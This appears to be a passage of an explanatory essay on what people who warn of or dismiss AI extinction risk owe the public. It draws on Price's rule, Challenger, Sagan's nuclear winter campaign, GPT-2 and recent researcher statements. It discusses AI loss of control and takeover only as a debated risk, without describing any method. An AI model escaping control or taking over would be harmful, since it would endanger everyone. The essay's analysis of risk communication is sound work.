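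The clearest examples of attention being taken away come from Britain. At the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects connected to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers argued that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with those issues. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and took bias out of its work, which alarmed the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI's effects on society. The Security Institute had limited staff and money, and ministers chose to use them on weapons, crime and cyberattacks rather than discrimination.

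Attention there shifted from bias to misuse by criminals and hostile states, more than to fear of a machine takeover. In the United States, officials dropped both safety and fairness at once. Wired reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had sent the partners of its AI safety institute a new agreement that no longer included the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness".

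## What do people who warn of catastrophe, or dismiss it, owe the public?

Talk of extinction can do harm even if it takes no attention away from other problems. A mistaken warning may frighten people needlessly or push governments into bad decisions, and a mistaken reassurance may leave both unprepared. People who speak publicly about AI can't be sure in advance which mistake they are making, but they still have to decide how to talk about a disaster that may never happen.

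### How unlikely is unlikely enough to ignore?

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, offers the rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. He thinks people forget this partly because it has no slogan as handy as "correlation is not causation", and he proposes his title as one.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused O-ring seals in its booster rockets to fail. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned his managers six months earlier of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first. Then one NASA official said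 he was "appalled", another asked "When do you want me to launch—next April?", and the managers overruled their engineers.

NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. At that rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 270 years and expected to lose about one. Engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger inquiry, that the chance was about 1 in 100. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, which is close to what the engineers expected.

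The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, and NASA treated that as a reason to fly. Price thinks that when ignoring a warning could do much more harm than heeding it, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to ignore it. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. Emergency doctors keep many people in hospital who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is far worse. Courts acquit some guilty people because convicting an innocent one is worse.

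How much evidence is enough to act on depends on how bad it would be to act wrongly and how bad it would be to wrongly do nothing. If missing a heart attack is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital, a doctor should admit anyone whose chance of having one is above about 1%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should be about 91% sure before convicting.

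Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, applied the idea to research itself, using studies of the toxic chemical dioxin as her example. She argued that scientists should consider the harm an error would do even while they interpret their data. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* replies that anyone who wants science to improve society should not ask individual scientists to do this. The objection is a good one for public warnings. If a researcher thinks the chance of disaster is 1% but says 10% because the stakes are so high, listeners who also allow for the stakes will count them twice. High stakes are a reason to warn the public about a 1% chance while still reporting it as 1%.

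Price uses his rule to criticize the 2023 editorial in Nature, in which the editors told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. They called such talk "fearmongering" and compared it to a magician's sleight of hand. Price objects that they dismissed scientists as eminent as Stuart Russell without comparable expertise, and with far more confidence than anyone could justify, though he takes no side on how dangerous AI is. He calls the dismissal "little short of reckless".

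The charge is fair to the editors' tone, because contrasting talk of extinction with "actual risks" implied that they knew the danger wasn't real. It is less fair to their main advice, because an editor can think a danger is real and still believe that other dangers deserve the space.

How much risk to accept is also unclear. Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. But he doesn't say whether the limit applies to each new model, to each year or to the whole technology. The often-quoted 1% annual risk of full-scale nuclear war is 100,000 times Price's figure, yet governments keep nuclear weapons.

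The larger problem with Price's rule is that ignoring a risk and tolerating it are different things. Studying a one-in-a-million danger takes few resources, so even a very small probability should be enough to justify it. Halting a technology that might cure diseases could lead to many deaths, so that should require a higher probability. Price's rule is convincing about what deserves attention, but it isn't enough to determine what governments should do.

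### Does the rule forbid everything?

If even a minute chance of disaster matters, it might seem that somebody could block any invention by imagining that it might end the world. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story that Nick Bostrom published in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a large reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance of getting it makes handing over the wallet a good bet on paper.

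Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry and gives two answers. The first is that people should consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, which the mugger lacks. The second is that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". His source for the second answer is weak because it is a 2021 survey of people who worked on long-term AI risk, but better figures also support it. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on disagreements about AI gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which is 12,000 times Price's aviation figure. Anyone who treats AI as a case of Pascal's mugging has to show that even those sceptics' estimate was far too high.

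Price's rule also applies to the remedies, since threatening to bomb data centres that break a ban on superintelligence might start a nuclear war. People on both sides can argue that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention, so they still have to compare probabilities.

### What mistakes cost

A government that accepts Price's rule can still misuse it. Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) reports that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as though it were certain. Price's rule is only that nobody should ignore a 1% chance. If officials treat it as 100%, almost any response looks justified, including emergency powers and war. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely because its leaders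 said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and then found no stockpiles. Alarm about AI has led to nothing comparable so far, but officials might misuse it in a similar way.

Warnings about AI can also feed an arms race, because military leaders may hear that AI is dangerous and conclude that it is powerful. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany never came close, but the letter helped to start the American effort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

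They oppose such a race and use a game to illustrate the case for racing. Two countries each score 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. But winning is worth 4 only if the winner can control what it builds. If leaders believed Coxon that nobody knows how to control such a system, they would expect less than 4 from winning, perhaps less than 3. In that last case, they would have no reason to race against a rival that was holding back. A warning about loss of control could therefore slow a race, while a warning that dwells on AI's power is more likely to speed it up.

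Frightened people may also give up. Forlini (2026), a reporter who covers AI every day for Fortune, complained after Coxon's resignation that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. A 1986 study of American high-school seniors, described in Powell's *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023), separated worry about nuclear war from despair. Students who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics. Those who thought annihilation was likely and that humanity would not survive were less interested in government and more likely to feel worthless. The study can't show that nuclear fears caused the despair, since unhappy teenagers may expect the worst of everything. But it gives people who warn of disaster a reason to say what could prevent it.

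Reassurance can do just as much harm. In 1989 a British working party judged it most unlikely that BSE, a brain disease of cattle, would harm people, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more than the warning, and in 1990 the agriculture minister offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. In 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain. A public inquiry later called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and found that the public had felt betrayed.

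#### The warning about GPT-2

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly fluent paragraphs, is the best-known false alarm about AI. The company announced the program in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release. Two recent graduates published their own copy in August. In November OpenAI released the full model and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

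Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the AI company Adaption, cited the GPT-2 episode in September 2026 as a reason to want evidence for the new warnings. GPT-2 now "seems like a quaint memory", she said in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*.

The alarm was false in that GPT-2 itself did little damage. But the harms OpenAI feared did become common with later models, and the company had called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. The precaution delayed the full release by nine months and could be reversed at any time, so it was reasonable by Price's rule. OpenAI also never said GPT-2 could kill everybody, so the case is weak evidence about people who say future systems could.

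The warning still damaged OpenAI's credibility, because people remember "too dangerous to release" better than the caveats. OpenAI could have limited the damage by giving a probability, without which nobody can say how wrong the warning was. If it had put the chance of serious misuse at 5%, people would have expected no serious misuse after 19 in 20 such warnings, and one year without any would have proved little.

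### Carl Sagan and nuclear winter

Carl Sagan, an astronomer made famous by his television series *Cosmos*, faced the same choices in 1983. He and four colleagues had written a paper on what they called nuclear winter, which the journal Science was due to publish on 23 December. Sagan announced the results on 30 October in Parade, a newspaper supplement that more than 10 million Americans received, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration thought a nuclear war was winnable or at least survivable, and Sagan believed changing their minds would take more than a scientific paper. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) reported disapprovingly that the organisers of a conference held the day after his announcement had hired a public relations agency in April.

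*Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983) described land temperatures falling to −25°C and staying below freezing for months, even after a summer war. It said that a war using less than 1% of the world's arsenals would be almost as bad if the weapons hit cities. Sagan saw "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". He admitted that his team might have left out something important, but asked whether it was cautious to assume that things would turn out better than the calculations when billions of lives were at stake. Price made the same argument 41 years later.

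He seemed to take the opposite view that winter in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, an essay for the journal Foreign Affairs. Sagan (1983) wrote there that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims about lesser matters. The two positions are compatible if the first applies to listeners, who should need little evidence before they look into a possible catastrophe, and the second to speakers, who should have a great deal before presenting one as established. In Parade, Sagan did not quite meet his own standard. He said that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the results and seemed to agree on the overall conclusion.

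That agreement did not last. Sagan's team had used a model that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it couldn't show how winds would bring warmth from the oceans to the land. Michael MacCracken, who used global models, told Retro Report that his group "didn't get anything like the result that Sagan was getting". By 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider were describing a "nuclear fall", meaning autumn, that could ruin harvests but probably would not wipe out humanity. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), called the affair the worst example of the "misrepresentation of science to the public".

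The critics were probably right about the temperatures and the extinction. But Sagan also wrote that most survivors would starve, and Xia's team reached much the same conclusion about the largest war it modelled, although scientists still dispute how much soot would rise. If Sagan had waited for scientists to settle the question, he would never have warned the public. Waiting eight weeks for publication in Science, however, would have done almost no harm, and other experts could have checked the calculations when the public first heard of them.

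Historians disagree about whether Carl Sagan's nuclear winter campaign changed anything. Many dismiss it as a political movement, while others think it influenced the debate in both superpowers. Smithsonian magazine reports that Mikhail Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. But Gorbachev also had a failing economy to rescue, which gave him other reasons to want fewer weapons. The effect was smaller in Washington, where the Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that a nuclear winter was possible but did not change its strategy.

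American opinion barely moved either. In September 1983, 59% of people polled said they worried "a lot" about nuclear war, and in December 60% did, Powell found. Sagan's article and *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that 100 million people watched, both came out between the two polls. In a discussion broadcast after the film, Henry Kissinger asked Sagan and the other guests, "Are we to make policy by scaring ourselves to death?" The polls suggest that Americans were already about as scared as they would get. In another December poll, 52% chose the economy as the country's top problem and 18% chose nuclear war. The polls show little sign of the despair that critics feared or the public pressure that Sagan wanted.

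Many scientists resented Sagan for using his fame in this way, and opponents attacked him personally to undermine the research. Physicists who supported Reagan's missile defence plans founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984, and it later used the same tactics against climate science, according to Smithsonian magazine. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming in South Asia. It didn't, and he later listed the forecast among his mistakes in a book. Forecasters also owe the public corrections like that, whether their forecasts were alarming or reassuring.

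### Speakers with a stake

Price advises people to listen to experts, to expect unwelcome news from them, and to remember that others may have an interest in discrediting them. This advice suits Challenger better than AI, because Boisjoly gained nothing by objecting to the launch, while the best-informed people in AI often own part of the companies they describe. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Ball adds that most predictions by people in the industry have been wrong.

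Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, trusts Coxon to report what his colleagues believe, but not to judge how a machine could exterminate a species. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan. His remark is useful evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is.

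Courts give extra weight to statements that hurt the person making them, and the public could do the same. But it is hard to know whom a warning hurts. Kantrowitz thinks the September warnings damaged the companies. Marcus thinks a decade of such talk has made the companies richer, because investors put in more money each time. He also estimates that people who warn of doom have raised close to a billion dollars for their own work, so campaigners have money at stake too.

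SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes the AI investor Azeem Azhar, who wrote that if Anthropic was honest about the risk of extinction, the risk should appear in the prospectus for its share sale. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company has to be more careful there than on social media.

### One warning and one dismissal

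Readers can ask speakers on either side which AI system they mean and by when, what any number they give is based on, and what they stand to gain or lose. Evan Hubinger's post of September 2026, in which he put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and Hooker's interview the same month can fairly be compared, since both are short statements by experienced researchers.

Hubinger does fairly well on the first question, since he gave an outcome and a time frame. He didn't say outright which systems he meant, though his next sentence was about superintelligence. He called the risk from current models low, but not in the post that 37 million people saw, and many of them could have thought he meant the chatbot on their phone.

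His phrase "I personally think" shows readers that the number is a judgement, but he did not explain how he reached it. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shares his worry, told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The public hears it as if Boeing's head of safety had said that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. One more sentence of explanation would have prevented much of that confusion.

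Hubinger's employer was public knowledge, but his post did not mention the coming share sale or any stake he had in it. It also mixed "we really do earnestly believe" with "I personally think", so readers could not easily tell the company's view from his own. Marks avoided this confusion by stating that he was writing in a personal capacity.

Hooker told NDTV that extinction "isn't a credible risk", but she did not say whether she meant today's models, those of the next few years, or any AI that people might ever build. Many people who fear superintelligence would agree with her about today's models. She gave no number, but she was still claiming that the probability is very low, and the only evidence she offered was that an earlier alarm had come to nothing. Much of the rest of her interview was about who would control a slowdown. She is right that large companies should not dictate the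 pace to everyone else, but that doesn't affect whether AI could kill people.

NDTV mentioned that she co-founded Adaption, but not that a smaller AI company might suffer from a slowdown on terms set by its biggest rivals. This possible conflict of interest doesn't make her wrong, any more than Hubinger's job makes him wrong.

Hubinger and Hooker both owed the public a reason, and Price would say that Hooker owed a better one. People who wrongly believe Hubinger may delay useful technology, whereas if they wrongly believe Hooker, they may all die. The difference is smaller when the proposed remedy is itself dangerous, as a war would be, but neither of them was proposing one.

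Marcus offers a better dismissal because he includes a date and a reason. He puts 2030 in his headline and says he doesn't expect machines to try to take over the world soon, though he presumes they will eventually become superintelligent. His reason is that he has never seen a convincing explanation of how such a machine would kill everyone, so someone who disagrees with him can try to supply one.
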